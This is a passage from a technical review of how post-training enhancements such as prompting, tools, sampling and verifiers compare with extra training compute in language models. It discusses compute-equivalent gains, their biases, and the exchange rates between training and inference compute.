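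The remaining six entries involve prompting, searching or sampling, and their inference multipliers are mostly between 5 and 200. Tree of Thoughts and LATS, for example, are scaffolds that explore many partial solutions before giving an answer. The survey found that techniques with higher CEGs tend to need more fine-tuning or more inference compute, but a high inference multiplier doesn't guarantee a high CEG. LATS has a CEG of over 10 and uses 80 times the inference compute, while the coding puzzles have a CEG of over 22 and use no extra inference compute. Adding majority voting to Minerva raised its fitted CEG on GSM8K only from 5 to 6 and used at least 16 times the inference compute. These comparisons are rough because the benchmarks and baselines differ, and many of the CEGs are lower bounds. They still show that the survey's overall result includes both gains from one-time work by the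 developer and gains that require extra compute at every use.

### Forecasting later gains

The survey measured most techniques separately and did not estimate how quickly they were improving. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the survey's figures into a trend in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), written for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models. They wanted to know how much more capable a model would become after its developer published it or someone stole it, since people could keep adding new techniques to it.

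They first adjusted each CEG to fit an imaginary "average task". For example, they put WebGPT's CEG at 20 for question answering but reduced it to 8 because a browser helps with only some tasks. They reduced RETRO's to 2, noting that its best result came from text that closely resembled the training data. For chain of thought they chose 3, a compromise between the 9 from PaLM and values of around 1.5 from a newer set of models.

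They then had to estimate how the techniques combine. Multiplying all the CEGs would count overlapping gains twice, so they first raised the CEG of each added technique to a power between 0 and 1. Few-shot prompting at 26 and chain of thought at 3, with an exponent of 0.5, combine to 26 × 3^0.5 ≈ 45. To combine the five groups of techniques, they ranked the group totals from largest to smallest and used

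total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

where each exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. The team calls the value of 0.6 arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. Their latest group totals are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into a CEG of about 45,000, while simple multiplication would give about 860 million. One of the totals also appears to contain a mistake. The total for data techniques rises from 30 to 134 when they add a technique with an exponent of zero, which should change nothing. Without that jump, the overall CEG would be about 19,000.

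The resulting trend was a tenfold increase in total CEG each year. The estimate ranged from about fourfold to fortyfold with other values the team considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments.

Part of this trend may come from using more inference compute. The team meant to include only techniques that multiply inference compute by at most 100, but their list includes the verifier at 200 and LATS at about 160. The survey gave 80 for LATS, but the team recalculated it as about 168, which the LATS developers confirmed. The team acknowledged that newer techniques generally use more compute and that the trend would be slower if compute were held fixed, but they expected the techniques they had missed to roughly offset this.

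The survey's largest gap was evidence on combinations of techniques, which researchers had rarely tested. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as techniques accumulate, but they had too little data to check. Lifland and colleagues found one case that suggested otherwise. It used HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several sources. They estimated a CEG of 4 for ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, and 400 for LATS. Multiplying these gives 1,600, and their estimate for the two together was about 1,850. However, all these estimates assume a straight line through the scores of only two models.

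Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 survey for newer models. *A Survey of Post-Training Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts more recent methods into supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback, and extra compute at the time of use. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements improve efficiency by a factor of 3 a year, on top of the gains from better pre-training. It cautions that nearly all the enhancements researchers have studied date from 2022 and 2023.

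MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. This is much higher than Anthropic's estimate but doesn't contradict it, because it includes improvements in pre-training as well as post-training. Neither estimate separates the effects of individual techniques, so the 2023 survey is still the main source for comparing techniques.

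## How far can a compute-equivalent gain be trusted?

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single CEG in their survey, but they think the figures are informative in aggregate. Aggregating over many techniques tends to average out random errors, but not errors that bias most of the figures in the same direction. Several known errors of that kind make the figures too high.

### Badly trained baselines

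The definition of the CEG assumes efficient training, but Google trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size. All three sizes were trained on the same 780 billion tokens, nearly 100 per parameter for the smallest model but only 1.4 for the largest. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models, but later research found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The survey elsewhere uses a rule of thumb that implies about 24 tokens per parameter. By that rule, Google would have done better to use PaLM 540B's compute to train a model of about 130 billion parameters on about 3 trillion tokens.

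The CEG of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting came from comparing PaLM 62B with the prompting to PaLM 540B without it, and Davidson and colleagues accept that it is an overestimate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the old balance of parameters and data to the new one cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 training budgets. If PaLM 540B's training was less efficient than the 62B model's by the same factor, the CEG would fall from 9 to about 2.4.

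Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate with newer models, using results from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That study tested models of several sizes from the AI developer Anthropic, with and without a chain of thought, to find out whether the written reasoning reflects how a model reaches its answer. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores of the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models without a chain of thought, then used it to estimate the smaller model's CEG, with model size in place of training compute. This substitution works if both models were trained on the same number of tokens, which Davidson and colleagues had to assume.

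The table shows their results, followed by the scores that Lanham and colleagues report for a 175-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | CEG at 52B | 175B without reasoning | 175B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.05 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 1.3 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.2 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 2 | 71% | 66% |
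| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 1.4 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1.5 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 1.4 | 96% | 96% |

Seven of the eight values lie between 1.2 and 2. The eighth, 0.05 for AQuA, is meaningless, as Davidson and colleagues say. The larger plain model scored worse than the smaller one, so the line slopes downwards and the formula converts an improvement into a reduction in compute. Yet reasoning helped the 175-billion-parameter model most on AQuA.

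The value for HellaSwag also looks doubtful. It is the highest of the eight, but reasoning lowered the larger model's score by almost five points. Reasoning may have helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. Or the score without reasoning may have fallen with model size here too, in which case dividing a loss from reasoning by a negative slope would produce an apparent gain.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to better-trained models and partly to less mathematical tasks. But these models also differed in having already been fine-tuned as assistants by Anthropic, and the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of giving worked examples. If both sizes trained on the same number of tokens, the larger one had less than a third as much text per parameter, so the new baseline may also be undertrained, though less severely than PaLM. The CEG of 9 clearly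 doesn't carry over to ordinary question answering, but we can't tell how much of it came from PaLM's poor training.

### Flat baselines

With a straight-line fit, the same 10-point gain can produce almost any CEG, depending on how steeply the baseline rises:

| Points added by ten times the training | CEG of a 10-point gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 |

This is how Minerva got its implausible CEG of 1,200,000 on MATH. A flat baseline also magnifies measurement errors. If ten times the training compute adds 5 points, give or take 2, the CEG of a 10-point gain could be anywhere from 27 to over 2,000.

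Baselines are flat near the top of a benchmark as well as near the bottom. On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model already scored 96 per cent, so neither reasoning nor more training could add more than 4 points, and a few lucky answers can change the CEG a lot. In the extreme case, where no bare model can attempt the task, a CEG has no meaning.

Davidson and colleagues reply that experiments can identify misleading cases like these, which researchers can then correct or exclude. That seems right, but the experiments need enough plain models to show the shape of the curve, and many papers in the survey tested only two or three sizes. Reporting the slope next to each CEG would at least let readers see whether a large number comes from a strong technique or a weak baseline.

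### Gains that change with scale

On the eight benchmarks above, Lanham and colleagues found that models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or nothing from a chain of thought. But on seven of the eight, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. A larger model more often reaches the same answer without writing out its reasoning, so the gain on a given task may grow with scale at first and then shrink as the task becomes easy.

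The survey measured each technique at whatever scale its inventors had used, from 125 million parameters for the self-written coding puzzles to 62 billion for some of the chain-of-thought results. Davidson and colleagues point out that if all techniques help larger models more, the differences in scale bias the comparison, because a technique would look better just for having been tested on a bigger model.

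Researchers have measured CEGs under controlled conditions, though for training methods. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports experiments by XLab, a research group at the University of Chicago. Josephson (2025) summarized them in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* for Epoch AI's newsletter. The team trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with about 50 and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps on the same dataset, and the team changed one component at a time. The target was the unmodified model's final loss, and the team counted how many steps each modified model needed to reach it. A model that reached it in 25,000 steps would have a CEG of 2. If a modified model never reached the target, the team used that model's best loss instead and compared how quickly it and the unmodified model reached that loss.

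| Change to the model | CEG at 50M | CEG at 110M |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization (stabilizes values inside the network) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the positions of tokens) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (runs attention faster on the chip) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (relates each token to fewer others) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

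This design avoids several of the survey's problems because it needs no fitted curve and no comparison between model families. But roughly doubling the model's size cut the combined gain from 3.48 to 1.80, although the paper classes all three changes as independent of compute. Two sizes so close together can't show whether the decline would continue at larger sizes. The runs were also short compared with the about 600,000 steps the full-size model needs to finish learning, so the CEGs mostly reflect how quickly the models learn early on.

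Two of the larger model's figures also don't fit the paper's definition. Multi-query and sparse attention reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both lower than the unmodified model's 3.542. They must therefore have reached the target within 50,000 steps, so their CEGs should be at least 1. Josephson adds that the team measured loss, not performance on useful tasks, and did not test techniques such as chain of thought or best-of-n sampling.

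Even larger experiments require extrapolating a long way. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, objects that Gundlach and colleagues used training runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to draw conclusions about models trained with 10²³. He notes that the relationship between a gain and scale might itself change at larger scales. He still thinks their results support the idea that some gains grow with compute, but he wants the experiments repeated with larger models.

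### Chosen benchmarks and narrow gains

Researchers who invent a technique have reasons to test it where it works well. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that inventors are more likely to include a larger plain model, and so provide enough data to calculate a CEG, if their technique beats that model. The survey then usually kept the highest CEG among the valid pairs of models on each benchmark. All three choices favour high estimates, and averaging over more techniques doesn't remove the bias.

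Tests by other researchers are a useful check. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tried chain-of-thought prompts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model on problems that require finding abstract patterns. The prompts didn't improve results overall. GPT-3.5 did better on two datasets, but all three models did worse on a multiple-choice text version of a visual pattern test. Lanham and colleagues chose benchmarks on which they expected reasoning to help, so the CEGs of 1.2 to 2 may be higher than a random selection of tasks would give.

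Even an accurate CEG can exaggerate how useful a technique is, because the technique may help with far fewer tasks than more pre-training would. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues consider chain of thought, majority voting and best-of-n sampling fairly general, but count many of the tools and verifiers as narrow.

There is no obvious way to combine narrow gains into one number. Suppose a tool has a CEG of 20 on one of five equally important kinds of task and 1 on the rest. The ordinary average is 4.8, but the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1.8. Lifland and colleagues used their own judgement to adjust CEGs to an average task.

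Davidson and colleagues answer that a narrow technique often has similar versions in other fields. For example, someone could train a verifier for biology experiments instead of mathematics. This is a good reason to expect more gains, but each new verifier would need its own data, and its gain would have to be measured separately. Ho raises the related problem that developers can tune a model to score well on benchmarks in ways that don't help with real work. He guesses that this should lower estimates of progress only slightly, because models generalize to some extent.

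### Why gains don't simply multiply

Multiplying the CEGs of two techniques overstates their combined gain if they correct some of the same mistakes. Suppose a plain model's score rises by 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. On a test of 100 questions, chain of thought fixes 20 wrong answers and a calculator also fixes 20, but 15 of these are the same. Each technique has a CEG of about 46, and multiplying them gives more than 2,100. Together they fix only 25 answers, for a CEG of about 120.

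Controlled experiments on training methods have shown overlaps of this kind. When Gundlach and colleagues combined their separately tested changes, the total gain over the older LSTM architecture was 7.9, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7. The XLab team found a much smaller difference. Their three helpful changes had a combined CEG of 3.48 in the smaller model, where the product was 3.65, and 1.80 in the larger one, where the product was 1.92. The discount evidently depends on which methods are combined, so we can't use either result to decide how much to discount a mixture of prompts, tools and voting.

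The apparent value of an improvement made after pre-training could easily depend on which improvements came before it, and AlphaCode provides some evidence of this. Its developers added six improvements to a 1-billion-parameter model one after another, letting it generate 1,000 candidate programs per problem. The share of problems it solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, but three of the six steps lowered it slightly. For example, adding information about each problem's topic and difficulty lowered the share from 7.7 to 6.8 per cent, and the next step, teaching the model to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions, raised it to 10.6 per cent. Some of the small drops may be noise.

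Techniques can also produce a larger gain together than they do separately. Sampling 100 answers doesn't help if the system submits one at random, and a verifier doesn't help if there is only one answer to choose from. Each alone has a CEG of 1, but together they had a CEG of over 26 on GSM8K. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, which seem likely once the techniques that depend on each other are in place.

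### When the baseline already includes the technique

The CEG of a chain-of-thought prompt compares a model that reasons in writing with one that answers immediately. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought even without such a prompt, so adding one makes much less difference and its CEG should fall towards 1. The reasoning may still be very valuable, but the CEG no longer reflects that value because the baseline model reasons too.

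Asking an instruction-tuned model to reason step by step can make it do worse. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared models' judgements about robots with those of people, and tried adding "Let's think step-by-step" to GPT-4's prompts. In one experiment, GPT-4 sometimes ignored the request or gave its reasons only after its answer. When the researchers insisted on reasons first, it did worse than with no such request. This is one task and one older model, so it doesn't show how much prompting adds to a current reasoning model, but it does show that the instruction can't be assumed to help.

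Ageing affects an instruction's inference cost differently from its gain. If the instruction makes a reasoning model write more without improving its answers, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 1, but the inference multiplier is above 1 and users pay for the extra output.

Other techniques have become part of the baseline in the same way. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues already described the training behind InstructGPT as standard practice. That training's CEG of over 3,900 was measured against the original GPT-3, so a forecaster who applied it to a model that already follows instructions would count the gain twice.

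### What a sound measurement needs

Davidson and colleagues recommend controlled experiments with one family of models, in which the plain and enhanced versions differ only in the technique. The developer should train every size with a good balance of parameters and data. Researchers should choose the benchmarks before they see any results and publish the results even for benchmarks where the technique didn't help.

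The model sizes need to cover a wide range of training compute, and more than the survey's minimum of three would be better where scores follow an S-curve. Researchers should test the technique at each size, since they can't tell from a single compute-equivalent gain (CEG) whether the gain grows or shrinks with model size. They should let the plain model do whatever it does by default, including reasoning.

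The compute count should also include everything the technique relies on. Ho notes that estimates for small models trained on a larger model's output usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Orca's CEG of about 10, for example, leaves out the training compute of GPT-4, one of its two teachers. By the survey's estimates, GPT-4 took about 250 times as much compute to train as Orca. Leaving this out is reasonable for someone who already has access to GPT-4, but not for someone who would have to train the teacher first.

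To test how two techniques combine, researchers need four versions of each model: one with neither technique, one with each alone, and one with both. Five techniques would require 32 versions, or 96 for three model sizes. Most of the compute for such a study would go to training the models. Once they are trained, testing another prompt or voting method takes only inference compute.

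## How much training compute can extra inference compute replace?

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't include the inference compute a technique adds to each answer. To account for both kinds of compute, researchers plot training compute against inference compute per answer, with both axes logarithmic, and draw a curve through the points where systems perform equally well. The curve runs from a heavily trained model that uses little compute per answer to a lightly trained model that reaches the same score by sampling, searching or reasoning at length.

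The slope of the curve gives the exchange rate, which is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) of inference compute that replace one OOM of training compute. A developer who trains with a tenth of the compute must use ten times as much inference compute per answer at a rate of 1, and a hundred times as much at a rate of 2. The span of the curve is the range over which this exchange is possible at a tolerable rate. Beyond it, adding more of one kind of compute hardly makes up for using less of the other.

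An inference multiplier alone doesn't give the exchange rate, because it compares the small model only with itself. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, sampling 100 solutions and choosing one with a verifier had a CEG of over 26, or 1.4 OOM of training compute, and an inference multiplier of 200, or 2.3 OOM. The larger model that the small one outperformed has about 26 times the parameters, so each of its answers takes about 26 times the compute. Replacing it with the small model therefore raises inference compute by a factor of about 8, or 0.9 OOM. The exchange rate is about 0.6 OOM of inference per OOM of training, compared with 1.6 from the multiplier alone.

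### Search in a board game

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured equal-performance curves for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations and runs the network at every node, so a larger tree uses more inference compute per move.

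The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies throughout training, had them play one another, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, with perfect play set at zero. In the range between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute raised the rating by about 500 points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time.

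Jones trained all the networks with a search tree of 64 nodes, then varied the tree from 1 to 512 nodes at test time on the largest board, nine by nine. Each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If a network needed 150 nodes to reach some rating, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 10. Another tenfold increase in training could shrink the search by at most a factor of 10, because a search must have at least one node.

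Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute could replace each other so easily, because he had expected test-time compute to be worth much less. He suggests that this is because a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that could arise.

Villalobos and Atkinson replicated and extended this experiment for their 2023 report. They modelled a network's rating as the sum of two S-curves, one for training compute and one for search nodes, using a flexible formula from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). In their model, the exchange rate depended on skill. Among weak players, replacing 1 OOM of training took slightly more than 1.6 OOM of inference. Near perfect play, 1.1 OOM of inference replaced 1.6 OOM of training, because larger networks no longer improved enough without more search. At perfect play,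 only one combination of training and search minimized both kinds of compute, so neither could replace the other. The report lists maximum spans of 1.6 OOM for both training and inference, but these come from different skill levels and don't describe a one-for-one exchange.

### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer can also make each answer cheaper by training a smaller model on more text, which is known as overtraining. Villalobos and Atkinson derived this trade-off from the scaling law in Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

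L = E + A N^−a + B D^−b

L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, and D its number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The second term is the loss due to limited size and the third is the loss due to limited data. Rewriting N and D in terms of inference compute per token (IC = 2N) and training compute (TC = 6ND) gives

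L = E + A (IC/2)^−a + B (TC/(3 IC))^−b

Holding L fixed and differentiating gives the slope of the equal-performance curve:

d log TC / d log IC = 1 − (a × size term) / (b × data term)

The slope is zero where a times the size term equals b times the data term. A model of this size reaches the given loss with the least training compute. If the developer makes the model smaller than this, the size term grows, and the data term has to shrink by the same amount, which takes more training text. The slope becomes negative, so reducing inference compute requires more training compute.

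The table shows how quickly the required training compute rises with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. All figures are relative to the model that needs the least training compute, and they are the same at every scale.

| Model size and inference compute per token | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| 1/5 | 26× | 5.3× |
| 1/8 | 800× | 100× |
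| 1/10 | 850,000× | 85,000× |

Halving the model's size takes almost no extra training compute, but going from an eighth to a tenth of the original size takes hundreds of times more. Slightly below a tenth, the size term alone exceeds the developer's target loss, so no amount of training text can reach the target. The last two rows extrapolate a long way, so the actual limit may be different.

Villalobos and Atkinson count only the part of a curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. Applying this cut-off in both directions leaves models between about one-sixth and four-fifths of the size that minimizes training compute. Over that range, 1.2 orders of magnitude of extra training compute saves 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute, which is the span they report.

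This exchange can't replace training compute for a model that already uses the minimum needed to reach its loss. Making the model larger at the same loss would raise both training and inference compute. To save training compute, the developer has to use the model differently, for example by sampling more answers.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) jointly optimizes the number of parameters, training tokens and samples under limits on training and inference compute. Repeated sampling shifts the best choice towards smaller, overtrained models, whose samples take less compute. This prediction still held after post-training, even though overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

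### A rule of thumb from 2023

Villalobos and Atkinson also studied pruning and repeated sampling in detail. In pruning, a developer repeatedly removes the least important parameters and retrains the rest. If each round removes a fifth of the parameters until a tenth remain, the total training compute is about 4.5 times that of a single run. In the largest image model they examined, pruning reduced inference compute by about 1 OOM and increased training compute by 0.7 OOM. The trade-off improved with model size, but they suspect that this trend came from overfitting. For repeated sampling, the trade-off depends on how easily someone can check the answers.

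They drew a rule of thumb from these cases. In most language tasks, they expect 1 to 2 OOM of extra inference to replace about 1 OOM of training. They exclude tasks that depend on particular facts or very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. If a task involves sequential reasoning or splits into easier parts, they expect 2 to 3 OOM of inference to replace about 2 OOM of training.

The rule covers a limited span, so it can't be applied repeatedly to replace an unlimited amount of training. Combining techniques extends the span only if they work in different ways. In Hex, the spans from search and from changing the balance between network size and training roughly added up, but Villalobos and Atkinson regard this as a special case. Pruning and overtraining, for example, both save inference by shrinking the model, so they probably can't be combined effectively. Unless new techniques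 behave very differently, Villalobos and Atkinson don't expect combinations to span more than three or four orders of magnitude.

The rule generalizes from one board game, image models and a few language benchmarks, so it is an informed judgement rather than a measured constant. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, nevertheless builds on it. Its example uses the least favourable end of the range, where it takes up to 100 times the inference compute to raise effective compute by one order of magnitude.

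The rule's quantitative basis doesn't include chain of thought, because Villalobos and Atkinson found little data on how the technique's benefit changed with additional inference compute. Researchers also usually either used it or didn't, which gives two data points instead of a curve. The closest substitute was Tree of Thoughts, whose accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of search nodes.

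### A small model and a large one on the same budget

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether extra inference compute can replace training compute on problems from the MATH benchmark in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They compared a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. The small model either searched for solutions using a verifier that scored each step, or revised its own answers after being fine-tuned to do so.

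They gave both models the same total compute for training and use. Suppose the small model takes X FLOP to train and Y FLOP to answer every question once. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, takes M(X + Y). The small model can therefore multiply its inference compute by a factor m such that X + mY = M(X + Y). With the usual FLOP counts, this gives

m = M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated over the model's lifetime divided by the number of training tokens. The less people use the model, the more inference compute the saved training pays for at each use.

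The table shows this calculation for M = 14 and the three values of R in the experiment. The third column divides m by 14, because one answer from the larger model also takes 14 times as much compute. The last column converts this into the exchange rate at which the two models break even.

| R | Inference multiplier for the small model | Compute per answer relative to the larger model | Break-even exchange rate |
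|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 | 18× | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5× | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1× | 0.05 |

With light use, the small model generally outperformed the larger one on easy and medium questions, which implies an exchange rate better than about 1.1. On easy questions it could do better even with heavy use. The larger model usually did better on the hardest questions, because search and revision helped very little with problems that the small model could almost never solve. Snell and colleagues concluded that training and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

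Several features of the test favour the small model. The larger model did not use search, voting or revision. It was also trained on no more text than the small one, which is probably not the best use of 14 times the compute. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers, then used that estimate to choose the best strategy without counting the compute used to generate those samples. The results therefore show that inference compute can replace training compute for problems within a model's reach, but they probably overstate how much it can replace.

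A later paper, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports a much larger substitution. With search, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems. The best strategy depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Parameter counts alone don't give the ratio of training compute, so this result doesn't yield an exchange rate between training and inference compute.

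### Public benchmark results up to 2026

Reasoning models made it easier to study chain-of-thought length, because many have settings for how much they reason. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, used public results to look for equal-performance curves among reasoning and non-reasoning models. The question arose from a MIRI proposal to limit training compute. Such a limit would be less effective if developers could compensate with more inference compute.

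The analysis combines benchmark scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It covers four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into bands by training compute and number of tokens, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

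Models trained with more compute scored higher at any number of tokens. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million output tokens for the benchmark run, while those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25) and calls it consistent with the 2023 rule. But the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude.

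The figure also counts tokens, not compute, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. If the models with less training are smaller, each of their tokens takes less compute, and the exchange rate is lower than the token counts suggest. How much lower depends on their sizes:

| Assumption about the model with ten times the training | Its active parameters relative to the other model | Increase in inference FLOP when the other model replaces it | Exchange rate |
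|---|---|---|---|
| Same size, more training text | 1× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Same size ratio as the two gpt-oss models | 1.4× | 10× | 1.0 |
| Parameters and text increased equally | 3.2× | 4.5× | 0.7 |
| Same text, more parameters | 10× | 1.4× | 0.2 |

The equal-increase assumption follows the usual advice for efficient training and gives a rate of 0.7, which is more favourable to inference than the 2023 rule. The gpt-oss assumption may be more accurate for recent mixture-of-experts models, whose active parameters can grow much more slowly than their training compute. None of these figures includes the extra attention compute for longer answers, which would raise the rate somewhat.

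The width of the training bands adds more uncertainty. Each covers half an OOM, so models in bands whose lower limits are ten times apart could differ in training compute by a factor of 3 to 32. Even with inference measured in tokens, the rate for an individual pair could then be between 0.8 and 2.3. Averaging ten models reduces this uncertainty but mixes models from different developers and years. Those that write the most tokens are often newer reasoning models, whose scores also reflect better training methods. We therefore can't tell from such a chart how more tokens would affect a particular model's score.

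Comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b avoids some of this confusion, since the company released both on the same day. The larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with the smaller model's 3.6 billion. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at different reasoning settings and found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but that which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests conversations that require tools, the smaller model gained more.

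The exchange rate for this pair therefore varies by benchmark. Giving both models more tokens widens the gap between their scores where the larger model gains more from reasoning, and narrows it where the smaller model gains more. If the gap narrows until the scores meet, inference can replace some of the training the smaller model lacks. The benchmarks where the larger model gained more tended to be harder, which fits what Snell and colleagues found for harder mathematics problems.

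### Where the exchange stops

In the 2026 analysis, scores for models from each half-year of releases first rose with the number of tokens, then levelled off or fell. The number of tokens at which scores stopped rising generally increased over time, but the gain for each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) found similar plateaus in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, using a better measure of inference compute. They ran 19 open models on five benchmarks and estimated the FLOP used per question, including attention and counting only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Accuracy levelled off below 10¹⁶ FLOP per question on GSM8K and a set of MATH problems, but kept improving at higher compute on GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics before flattening.

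Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less inference compute. Because the smaller models saved both parameters and inference compute, this result doesn't show a trade-off between the two. Differences in training methods probably explain part of it.

Plateaus across many models are also hard to interpret because models write more when they fail. Prucs and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the models they evaluated used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. A model that can't solve many of the questions may therefore have a low score and a high token count. That doesn't mean its long answers caused the low score, or that a stronger model would stop improving at the same length.

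Better use of the inference budget can postpone a plateau in performance. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared several methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No method was always best, but the best available performance for each type of model kept rising with the budget. Returns may still diminish, since each gain can be smaller than the last. The results suggest that some plateaus are caused by the method rather than the model.

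In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, Levi (2026) offers a theory of why training affects the value of extra attempts. In this theory, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^−β. Training increases β, up to a limit set by how many very hard problems the task contains. Suppose β is 0.3 for a poorly trained model and 0.6 for a better one. Halving the share of unsolved problems would take about ten times as many attempts for the first model and about three times as many for the second.

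The exchange rate therefore changes along the equal-performance curve. Levi advises training until the exponent stops rising, then using additional compute for more attempts. The theory describes a simple linear model with a perfect answer checker. Levi found the same pattern in an image classifier and in a small language model fine-tuned on up to 6,309 solutions from a larger one. Nobody has shown that this pattern determines the best compute budget for a large language model.

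More inference can make the result worse if the system uses an imperfect judge to choose among answers. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed a mathematical model in which a judge scores k samples and the system favours those with high scores. With an accurate judge, the error keeps falling as k grows, and on easy enough tasks additional samples reduce it more than the same proportional increase in training data. If the judge is poor, the error falls up to some number of samples and then rises, because a larger sample contains more wrong answers that the judge overrates. They saw the same reversal when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered GSM8K questions and another language model judged the answers. Once the error starts rising, the equal-performance curve bends back, and a developer who draws more samples needs a better-trained model to keep the same score.

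## What do repeated sampling and majority voting gain for each extra sample?

The value of an extra sample depends on how the system selects the answer it submits. If it can check every sample for correctness, one right answer among thousands is enough. With majority voting, the right answer has to be the most common one, and with a verifier, it has to get the highest score.

### When the system can check every answer

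Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in ten attempts, 63 per cent in a hundred, and almost 100 per cent in a thousand. An extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed, so after k attempts the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to that chance. This gain gets smaller with every attempt.

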